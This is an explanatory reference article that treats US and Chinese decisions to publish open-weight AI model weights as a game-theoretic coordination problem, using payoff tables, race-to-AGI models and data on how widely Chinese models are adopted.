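# Open-weight AI releases by the United States and China as a coordination dilemma

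## Open-weight models and who decides to release them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Firms in the United States and China publish such models, and the most popular ones now come from China. Publishing the weights spreads a firm's technology around the world at little cost to users, but it also gives that technology to criminals and hostile states, and the firm cannot take it back. Officials in Washington and Beijing have begun to ask whether their firms should keep some models private. The value of one country's restraint depends on what the other does, which makes this a problem for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

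### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it. Training adjusts those numbers, often over weeks and on thousands of chips, until the function predicts text well. Nearly everything the trained model can do depends on the weights and a fairly short program that runs them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China (2026). At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

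Most people use AI without touching such a file. The developer keeps it on its servers, and customers send requests through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which one program calls another). This is called hosted access, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, as CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains. A host can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, and repair or withdraw the model. But hosting can also expose users' prompts to the provider and shut out people who cannot pay or do not qualify, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release decisions.

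Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, to adapt it to a hospital's records or remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Commey assumes that a capable adversary will be able to remove the refusals, though they may still deter casual misusers.

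Releasing a model's weights does not make it fully open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, also asks for a description of the training data detailed enough to let others build something equivalent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied one, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that some licences also limit what users may do with the weights. The missing data matters little for the dangers at issue here, because a user needs only the weights to run and change the model.

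Recall fails for a simple reason. A downloaded file works without any contact with its publisher, and each copy can produce more copies. The developer may delete the download page or attach a stricter licence to the next version, but the copies already on other people's disks keep working. Commey enters this as a one-time loss that the open policies carry and that hosted access, in the baseline case, does not. (Hosting has its own version of the problem if somebody steals the weights.)

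Hardware slows the spread of open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. Anyone can therefore have a copy of Kimi K3, but only cloud companies, governments and other well-funded organizations can run it at full speed. This barrier weakens as computing gets cheaper, while existing copies remain available.

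### Four releases, and the current leader

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. It described its training method in a technical report but did not release the training data. In Webster's view, the release showed that China was less far behind than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had believed.

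OpenAI, whose business depends on hosted models, followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two models of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The company reported that before release it had fine-tuned the larger model for misuse, to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it, and judged that the result fell below the "High" level in its safety rules. Two days later it released GPT-5, its best model, only as a hosted service.

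Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 to customers of its own service, on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. Within days of the launch, demand had overwhelmed the company's computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Until the weights were published, K3 was an ordinary hosted product, and Moonshot could still have changed its mind about releasing them. Afterwards, any company with enough chips could serve the model to its own customers. Krywko thinks the release made commercial sense because it lets a firm short of computing power get its model onto other people's machines.

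Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer on August 10, 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, August 2026), and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged Washington to lower the barriers to open models. Mozilla wrote in September that a major US laboratory had recently "returned to open weights", very likely referring to this release. Meta's earlier Llama models had made it the best-known American publisher of weights.

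The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was another of Moonshot's, Kimi K3.1 Pro. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) gives figures from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open models against a fixed early version of a widely used index of test scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a gap of a few months by Raschka's method. The index averages over many tasks, so it is a poor guide to any single ability, especially cyberattack skills. Moonshot deliberately reduced those skills in K3.1 Pro before release, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

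### Firms publish, governments permit

In all four cases a company made the decision, and its reasons were a company's reasons: attention, investors, talent, customers who would later pay for something else. Commey writes the firm's position in one line. A laboratory that picks release policy $r$ gets

$$U_L(r) = \pi_r - \chi J_r$$

where $\pi_r$ is its profit under that policy, $J_r$ is the total harm that follows (with later harm counting for less), and $\chi$ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model adds 10 to profit and 100 to harm. A laboratory that bears a twentieth of the harm loses 5 and gains 10, so it publishes. A government that has to answer for most of the harm would want to stop it, unless the government sees gains that never reach the firm's accounts, such as foreign developers who go on to build with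 the country's technology.

Commey's benchmark is a planner who counts everyone's harm and benefit. A real government mostly counts the effects on its own citizens, so it falls somewhere between the laboratory and the planner.

Governments can therefore encourage, tolerate or forbid a release, and in 2026 both governments shifted their positions. The White House set up a voluntary programme under which companies submit their most advanced models for review before launch. On August 4 it told US firms that the programme would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. In the preceding weeks, senior officials had considered harsher measures against Chinese developers, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing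 business with them. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned instead to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on New York Times reporting. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had still not blacklisted any of these developers for copying American models.

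Beijing initially tolerated open-weight releases but has been adding conditions. In July 2026 officials discussed possible limits on overseas access to top models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On October 16 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on advanced AI and began requiring firms to register such exports in advance, before the rules were final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls this step unprecedented for a draft. Six days later an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing.

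ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that China's proposed export controls would apply to transfers of the underlying technology but not to websites, apps and APIs. So Beijing, too, distinguishes between hosted access and weights. The controls would also not cover technology already made public through open-source release, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which still described the scheme as a proposal in early December.

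### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The Trump administration set out its position in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration argues that open models let startups avoid depending on one supplier, let businesses and agencies keep sensitive data in-house, and give academics the weights they need for rigorous experiments. It also argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research, and it wants the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values". It writes that whether to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government's job is to create a supportive environment. The concrete measures are modest, such as easier access to computing power for startups and academics and help for small businesses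 that want to adopt open models. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), some members of the administration already worried that China was benefiting from what American firms shared, but the plan still backed openness.

China's clearest statement came a year later, on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Speaking to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also asked them to keep AI "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring and emergency response, and always under human control, and he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Without naming any, he objected to governments that stretch national security too far in AI and put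 their own security above that of others.

Headlines emphasized the first point and mostly left out the second. Webster thinks that reading is wrong, and the text supports him. The phrase about open source and openness comes from a 2017 Chinese plan, written before today's language models existed, and Xi had already paired development with security in 2014. Webster concludes that Beijing has embraced open models without yet deciding how to balance them against control. The export proposal three months later fits his conclusion. Neither government has publicly proposed that the two countries hold back open weights together.

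### States as players

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choice affects the result, and a move is one of the options open to a player. A payoff is a number that ranks how much a player likes an outcome, and higher is better. A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular move by the other side. An equilibrium is a pair of moves that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing its move alone.

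Two bakeries on one street must each decide whether to open on Sundays. The table gives the first bakery's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second closes | Second opens |
|---|---|---|
| **First closes** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **First opens** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

The first bakery does better to open on Sunday whether the second closes (7 against 5) or opens (3 against 2). The same is true for the second, so both open and get 3 each, although both would prefer the 5 they get when both close. Now suppose that opening alone brings in only 4, because most customers stock up on Saturday. Each bakery then does better to close if the other closes, so there are two equilibria, one with both closed and one with both open. An agreement to close on Sundays can now last, whereas with the original payoffs it would fall apart.

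The players in the game over open weights are the United States and China. Each can release a given model's weights or withhold them, in which case the developer can still sell hosted access. Neither government trains these models, so treating each state as a single player needs justification. The simplification is reasonable when a government can change what its firms publish, through law, money or informal pressure, and when its preferences are stable enough to represent with one set of payoffs.

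China comes close on the first count. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop a release, by legal means or others, and infers from Kimi K3's release that officials considered it an acceptable risk. Later in 2026, after what Ding and Anderson describe as a series of government signals about AI risk, Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This suggests government influence but doesn't establish it, since a company with a cloud business has commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself. As Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Beijing is not stopping open releases but is making clear that it can. China looks weaker on the second count, if Webster is right that its leaders have not settled the balance.

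The United States is harder to treat as a single player, because its stated policy leaves the choice to developers and its firms disagree. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued for open models, and that the administration's position shifted under that pressure. Leaving the choice to firms is still a move by the government, since their releases have the same effects abroad as releases it ordered.

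A country withholds a model only if every firm able to build it keeps it private, so one company can decide for the whole country by publishing its weights. A two-player game also leaves out firms in other countries that publish weights, such as Mistral in France. This omission matters little while the strongest open models come from the United States and China, but it would matter much more if a firm elsewhere caught up.

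## The payoffs of releasing and withholding

A government that lets its firms publish weights gains influence abroad and accepts some danger at home, and the size of each depends on what the rival government does. The table below shows these payoffs in the same form as the bakery game, with the American payoff first in each cell. The table is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities behind its letters well. When both states withhold, each gets zero, so every other entry is a change from a world in which the model's weights stay private and firms sell only hosted access.

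| | China withholds | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **US withholds** | 0, 0 | −l − h, g − h |
| **US releases** | g − h, −l − h | s − h − e, s − h − e |

A state that releases alone gains g in adoption, because developers around the world build on its model. If both release, they share those developers and each gains s, which is normally smaller. A state that withholds while its rival releases loses l as customers move to the rival's technology. Once either state releases a model, both suffer harm h, for instance from criminals who use it to break into hospitals. The term h appears in every cell except the top left, because a published model can be copied across borders and can hurt the state that withheld as badly as the one that published. A second comparable release adds a further harm e, which may be small if attackers already have what they need.

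Suppose that China withholds. The United States gets g − h if it releases and 0 if it doesn't, so releasing tempts it when

$$g > h.$$

If China releases instead, the United States gets s − h − e by releasing and −l − h by withholding. The harm h appears on both sides and cancels out, so the best reply to a release is another release when

$$s + l > e.$$

Both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual release when

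$$h + e > s.$$

Because of this cancellation, even a very dangerous model gives a state no reason to hold back once its rival has published a comparable one, unless the extra harm e outweighs everything the state gains by releasing too.

### Three games from one table

Let g = 4, s = 1, l = 2 and e = 0.5, with h free to vary. These numbers are invented.

| What a state gets if | h = 0.3 | h = 2 | h = 6 |
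|---|---|---|---|
| it releases alone | 3.7 | 2 | −2 |
| both withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both release | 0.2 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| it withholds alone | −2.3 | −4 | −8 |

When h is 0.3, the game is a deadlock. Each state does better by releasing, whatever the other does, and both prefer the payoff of 0.2 from mutual release to the 0 from mutual restraint. A treaty against releases would make both worse off, so neither has a reason to negotiate one.

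When h is 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Releasing is still the better move whether the rival withholds (2 rather than 0) or releases (−1.5 rather than −4). Both states therefore release and get −1.5 each, although both would get 0 if they withheld. Each would willingly sign an agreement to withhold, but would then do better by breaking it.

At h = 6 the temptation disappears. A state whose rival withholds gets 0 by withholding and −2 by releasing, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual release is one too, since a state that expects a release prefers −5.5 to −8. This is an assurance game, and the result depends on how much each state trusts the other. Withholding pays on average only if the probability that the rival withholds is greater than

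$$\frac{s+l-e}{(s+l-e)+(h-g)}.$$

At h = 6, a state would need to be 56 percent sure that its rival will withhold. At h = 4.5, where the harm only just exceeds the gain, it would need to be 83 percent sure.

With these numbers, the deadlock ends at h = 0.5 (s − e) and the prisoner's dilemma ends at h = 4 (g). A series of choices can cross the lower threshold even when each choice alone stays below it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely earns more in every round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. The paper calls the single round a deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so unsafe play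 leaves both worse off once that risk passes about 13 percent. In the experiment, the risk falls only on the player who took it, but harm from published weights also falls on the other side, which makes the problem worse.

A more elaborate game in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) produces a similar progression. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and at high levels, pacing is the only equilibrium. In the release game, by contrast, mutual release remains an equilibrium at h = 6 and would remain one at h = 600.

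The difference comes from timing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. A firm that pauses leaves its rival alone in front, where the rival's own lead is what creates the danger, so the rival has its own reason to slow down. A state that withholds can have the same effect on its rival only until somebody publishes, because a state cannot slow down a release that has already happened. (Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.)

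### When the two states see different harms

The two governments may face different values of h, or believe that they do. Suppose one puts h at 2 and the other at 6, with everything else as before. The payoff of the state that puts h at 2 is listed first.

| | Other state (h = 6) withholds | Other state (h = 6) releases |
|---|---|---|
| **State with h = 2 withholds** | 0, 0 | −4, −2 |
| **State with h = 2 releases** | 2, −8 | −1.5, −5.5 |

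The state with h = 2 releases whatever the other does. The state with h = 6 would never release first, but it expects the other to release, and it prefers the −5.5 it gets from releasing too to the −8 it gets from withholding alone. One state's temptation to release is therefore enough to make mutual release the only equilibrium, even though the other state did not want to release and both would prefer a payoff of zero.

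The more worried state could offer the tempted state a concession, perhaps in trade or chips, in return for withholding. If the concession were worth 3 to each side, the tempted state would get 3 by withholding, more than the 2 it could get by releasing. The worried state would end at −3, still better than −5.5.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers whether states should pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. It describes a comparable case called Subversion, in which the leading state fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the state behind sees a small chance of overtaking it and races. Open weights fit this pattern loosely, since American firms lead in closed models and Chinese firms in open ones. A state whose firms can't win on the quality of hosted models has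 less to protect by keeping weights private.

### The race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma

The most explicit argument that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma concerns a related choice, how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a technology that could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organization RAND, models this choice as a game. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that spends less on reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and gets A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates,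 both lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

Invented numbers show how it works. Let A = 100, B = 60 and x = 0.3. Two countries at the baseline pace expect 80 each. A country that accelerates alone expects 88 minus c, so acceleration brings it an extra 8 before the cost. If c is 5 it ends up with 83 and is glad it accelerated, but when both accelerate they get 75 each, 5 less than if neither had. If c is 10, the lone accelerator gets 78 and would have done better to stay at the baseline. The general rule is that the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

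$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

and what RAND calls a coordination game, the assurance game of the release problem, when the inequality runs the other way. So the RAND result is conditional despite the title. Abraham and colleagues conclude that Washington and Beijing are stuck if both think the prize exceeds the risk, and that they could cooperate if they came to share the opposite view and could check on each other.

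The RAND payoffs can be written in the release game's notation. Measured from the outcome in which both countries stay at the baseline, g and l both equal (0.5 − x)(A − B), h equals c, and s and e are zero. What one country gains by accelerating alone the other loses, and if both accelerate the gains cancel. Mutual restraint therefore beats mutual acceleration whenever c is above zero, which rules out a deadlock. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c in their appendix and find that mutual acceleration would then be best for both, but they regard this case as implausible for AGI. For open weights, a deadlock requires only that the harm be smaller than the benefit both countries get when developers everywhere have good free models. The RAND conclusion therefore carries over to models whose harm far exceeds that shared benefit, but it offers little guidance on other models.

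A second version of the RAND game spreads the race over many rounds and gives the countries interim returns until AGI arrives. These returns matter for open weights because they start soon after release. If a lone accelerator earns 1 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, the cost needed to deter it rises from 8 to 17. This calculation uses the numbers above and assumes that any given round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI and that each country fixes its pace for good.

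*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the prisoner's dilemma by another route. In its formula for geopolitical competition, a state values its own capability minus a fraction ψ of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone loses security. The formula can also be applied to adoption. If a release adds 4 to a state's standing whether or not the other side releases, each state gains s = 4(1 − ψ) when both release, and a state that withholds alone loses 4ψ. With e still at 0.5, the deadlock lasts until h reaches 2.5 when ψ is 0.25 (s = 3), but only until h reaches 0.5 when ψ is 0.75 (s = 1). The prisoner's dilemma ends when h reaches 4 in both cases. Two officials could therefore agree that a model would do harm of 2 and still disagree about whether the game is a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, because one wants his country to prosper and the other wants it to stay ahead. In the RAND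 game, ψ is in effect 1.

### The case for a truce

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that if building superintelligence carries a real chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home, each state would rather nobody built it. In the release game's notation, they are claiming that h exceeds g. This may well be true of superintelligence, but nobody has shown it for any model whose weights are now public.

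Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, make a different argument, which depends on how close the two countries are. Writing in Lawfare a few weeks after DeepSeek-R1 had persuaded many Americans that their country should race harder, they compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who leads by nine and a half miles may sensibly run, but two runners on the starting line would do better to agree to cancel the race, since each faces an even chance of death. Goldstein and Salib think the same holds for countries that fear domination more than they want to dominate. They add that when each further step ahead is worth more than the last, effort gains the least near a tie, and the rival can match it anyway. They propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory at the frontier,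 with shared profits and control.

The footrace supports only one of the three conditions, h + e > s, by giving two level rivals a reason to prefer stopping to running. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a mutual truce, so this condition alone does not make the race a coordination dilemma. The runner who keeps going after the other has stopped collects $50 million, so the temptation to cheat is as large as it could be. The point about effort near a tie bears on cheating because it implies a small g, but it may not apply to open weights. If developers tend to settle on one family of models and stay with it, a slight lead at the right moment could be worth a great deal.

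Roussel and colleagues' formulas support Goldstein and Salib's claim that parity makes a truce easier to keep, even though they write that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are neck and neck. They measure the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence in multiples of the value of a safe win, and assume that a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With winner-takes-all stakes and little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause between level states can hold once the harm reaches about 1.6. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of races run at equal pace, the harm has to reach about 3.6, because sprinting raises the laggard's small chance of winning by a larger factor than it would raise an even chance. Parity still doesn't make a truce likely, because both level states race when the harm is below 1.6, and between 1.6 and about 8.9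 a mutual race can sustain itself just as well as a mutual pause.

### The view that there is no dilemma

Some people think it is a mistake to picture the two countries as rivals tempted to defect. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues that AI competition is a contest between platforms in which many can win and success is measured by how widely people use the technology. He objects that the prisoner's dilemma assumes a single round without communication, whereas Washington and Beijing deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the other does. He prefers the stag hunt, an assurance game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for hares alone.

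Talking doesn't remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, since a state can promise restraint and then publish. Repetition can help if the threat of later retaliation outweighs the immediate gain, but how well that works for releases that nobody can undo is a separate problem. Graylin thinks the commercial side of the rivalry resembles a repeated stag hunt, but he concedes that the security side resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He also considers misuse by hackers and terrorists a larger and more certain threat than a rival's breakthrough. His argument gives good reasons to think that s is well above zero, but it does not compare s with the harm he worries about.

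Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper come closer to making the comparison. Writing in The Wire China, they argue that open weights create value all over the world, which makes it hard to treat one country's progress as another's loss. They say the risks are global too, and warn that a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against open models. They propose shared standards for high-risk open-weight models only. This makes sense in the release game, because h depends on the model. Releasing a small translation model can be a deadlock, while releasing a model that finds and exploits software flaws is a prisoner's dilemma, so the same two governments can be right to want the first published and the second kept private.

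The record of releases can't distinguish a deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games the two states would let their firms publish, which is roughly what they did until mid-2026. The games differ in whether the governments would accept a ban that bound them both. Neither has publicly proposed one, which is weak evidence for a deadlock, though a government that expected the other to cheat might also keep quiet. Official Chinese language supports both readings. Webster notes that even the country's rules on generative AI call for equal emphasis on development and security.

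### Firms, other releasers and guesses about harm

Treating each country as one player leaves out the companies, which bear only a small share of the harm and may publish even when h exceeds g for their state. Graylin attributes Chinese openness to commercial choices. In this account, Alibaba opened its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud, DeepSeek opened its models to attract researchers, and MiniMax did so to build a community of developers. Commey points out that a company that earns its money from hosted access may instead keep a model private when publishing it would do more good than harm, because the company collects the subscriptions and doesn't bear the loss to defenders who go without the model. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), the developer of a general model bargains with a specialist firm over revenue if the model is closed, and gains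 only reputation if it is open. National advantage is not a factor in the developer's choice.

The two-player table also makes restraint look easier than it is. If each developer able to publish a dangerous model has an independent one-in-ten chance of deciding that the gain exceeds the harm, the chance that all of them hold back is 81 percent with two developers and 35 percent with ten. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that adding states to their race would narrow the conditions under which a pause makes sense.

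Disagreement about the harm, h, has a similar effect. If three developers would each gain 4 from a release and estimate its harm at 3, 5 and 7, the average estimate of 5 favors withholding. But the developer who estimated 3 publishes, and everyone bears whatever harm follows. No one can yet show that the estimate of 3 is wrong. Commey lists the number of attackers whom only a public release would enable, and the harm they would do, among the quantities still unmeasured, and these make up a large part of h. Commey also computed the best release policy for thousands of combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of them when the inputs had narrow ranges and in 32.3 percent when the ranges were wide.

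Estimates of the harm from releasing models seem to be rising in China. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries, and that Tencent, like Moonshot, cut back the cyber functions of its latest model, Hy4, before releasing it. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

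The table doesn't include the option of removing dangerous abilities from a model before release, which can undermine mutual restraint. Suppose that removing them lowers h from 6 to 2 and leaves g at 4. Mutual release then leaves each state worse off by 1.5 instead of 5.5. But h is now below g, so a state whose rival withholds does better to publish, and the mutual restraint that was possible when h was 6 can no longer hold. Both states would be better off if both published than if both withheld only if h fell below 0.5.

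## What a country gains when developers adopt its models first

A government has a reason to release alone only if the adoption gain, g, exceeds the harm. The adoption gain is everything a state and its firms get when developers around the world build on their models. The payoff table shows it as one number, but it has several parts, which go to different people and last for different lengths of time.

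### What the gain consists of

The most visible gain is derivative models, which other people make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a published model. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared official releases with their fine-tuned descendants on standard tests. In every size class, the best descendants repeatedly matched or beat the original, and small models improved the most. When the people who adapt a model publish their work, the original developer can study it for free.

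A developer who has learned the quirks of one model family and written software around it also has a reason to use the same family for the next project. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* makes a strong version of this argument, in which each installation can pull developers, tools and infrastructure toward the country that set the default.

Publishing a model's weights earns nothing directly, but cloud companies can earn money by running the model. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is also China's leading cloud provider. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) suggest that Singapore's decision to build its national model on Qwen may bring cloud customers to Alibaba from across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek has no large cloud business, but Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its own cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in the region. Such a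 sale counts toward China's g even if DeepSeek gets none of the money. Likewise, an American cloud company that hosts Qwen earns money that China doesn't. Meinhardt and colleagues think it is still unclear how lucrative any of these strategies will be.

Two other parts of the gain, influence over technical standards and goodwill, are harder to measure. Chinese policy documents link open models to influence over standards, according to Jin and colleagues. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes the organization as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad, and adds that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. Beijing seeks goodwill by presenting open models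 as help for countries that can't afford to build their own, in implicit contrast to American export controls. Both powers can earn goodwill at once, so it counts toward s, the gain when both release, as well as g.

Finally, free models push down a rival's prices. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have bet on fees to repay the cost of their data centres, and that Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the ability at a fraction of the cost. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and beat Fable 5 in one test of web design. Cheap models hurt American sellers but help American buyers, so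 price pressure adds to l, the loss of the side that withholds, by less than the sellers' lost revenue. It adds to China's own gain only if Beijing values those losses for their own sake.

### How widely developers have adopted Chinese models

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which counts downloads and lets uploaders name the parent model of a derivative. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) found that 70 percent of the new derivatives that appeared in February 2026 had a Chinese parent, up from 10 percent in November 2023. They followed roughly 1,500 leading language models and counted derivatives that named one of these as their parent and had more than five downloads. They left out copies that only repackage a model to run on home computers.

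The figure covers one month's new language models. The Chinese share of all existing derivatives is almost certainly lower, because that total includes the years when French and American models led. Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 that February may also have raised the figure. Qwen alone accounted for 69 percent, so China's lead in derivatives comes from one company, Alibaba. If Alibaba keeps more of its models private, as it did with its newest flagship, China loses more of this gain than it would if any other firm did the same.

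Download figures vary with the method. Lambert and Brand add up the downloads of their leading language models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, cover models of every kind, including image generators, but count at most one download per user per day and only models less than a year old. Hugging Face (2026) published its own figure in a spring report, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American figure for the same period. A South Korean think tank, Rockbridge Network Korea, looked instead at what one country's developers had used to make 1,845 new models, as Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (2026) relates. (Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the study is Korean.)

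| Measure | Period | Chinese | American | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, leading language models | to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of downloads, recent models of all kinds | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Share of downloads, Hugging Face's count | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Hugging Face, daily.dev |
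| Parent of new South Korean models | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% | Global Times |

China leads in every row, though by very different margins. The share of new Korean models derived from Chinese ones rose from 1.2 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2025.

Some governments have built on Chinese weights too. The Japanese government's Geniac programme paid part of the cost of Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model when it appeared in March 2026. The model's configuration files showed that it was adapted from DeepSeek V3. Another Geniac model, from the laboratory Abeja, builds on Qwen, and so does Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion. Homeland Security Newswire treats these cases as a sign of Chinese reach into advanced democracies. China's gain from them is less obvious, because Rakuten can run its model on its own machines and DeepSeek need not receive any money or data. China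 would gain later if Japanese engineers chose DeepSeek again or bought Chinese services to go with it.

Scientists use Chinese models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among research papers relying on a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of the open-weight choices. Qwen appeared in 22 percent of those papers and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7 percent. Jin and colleagues found that American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies use the Chinese models in their published papers. Jin's team suspects that lawyers and compliance officers discourage companies from admitting that they use Chinese models. If so, patents understate that use, but this reluctance also limits what China gains, as do government bans on buying the models.

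### What download counts cannot show

A download is a request for a file, and software tests make many of these requests automatically. Longpre and colleagues point out that the popular program vLLM, for example, fetches a small, outdated model every time its developers test it. But a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one to the count. These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. Lambert and Brand do find that downloads move together with their other measures, which is some reassurance about the trend.

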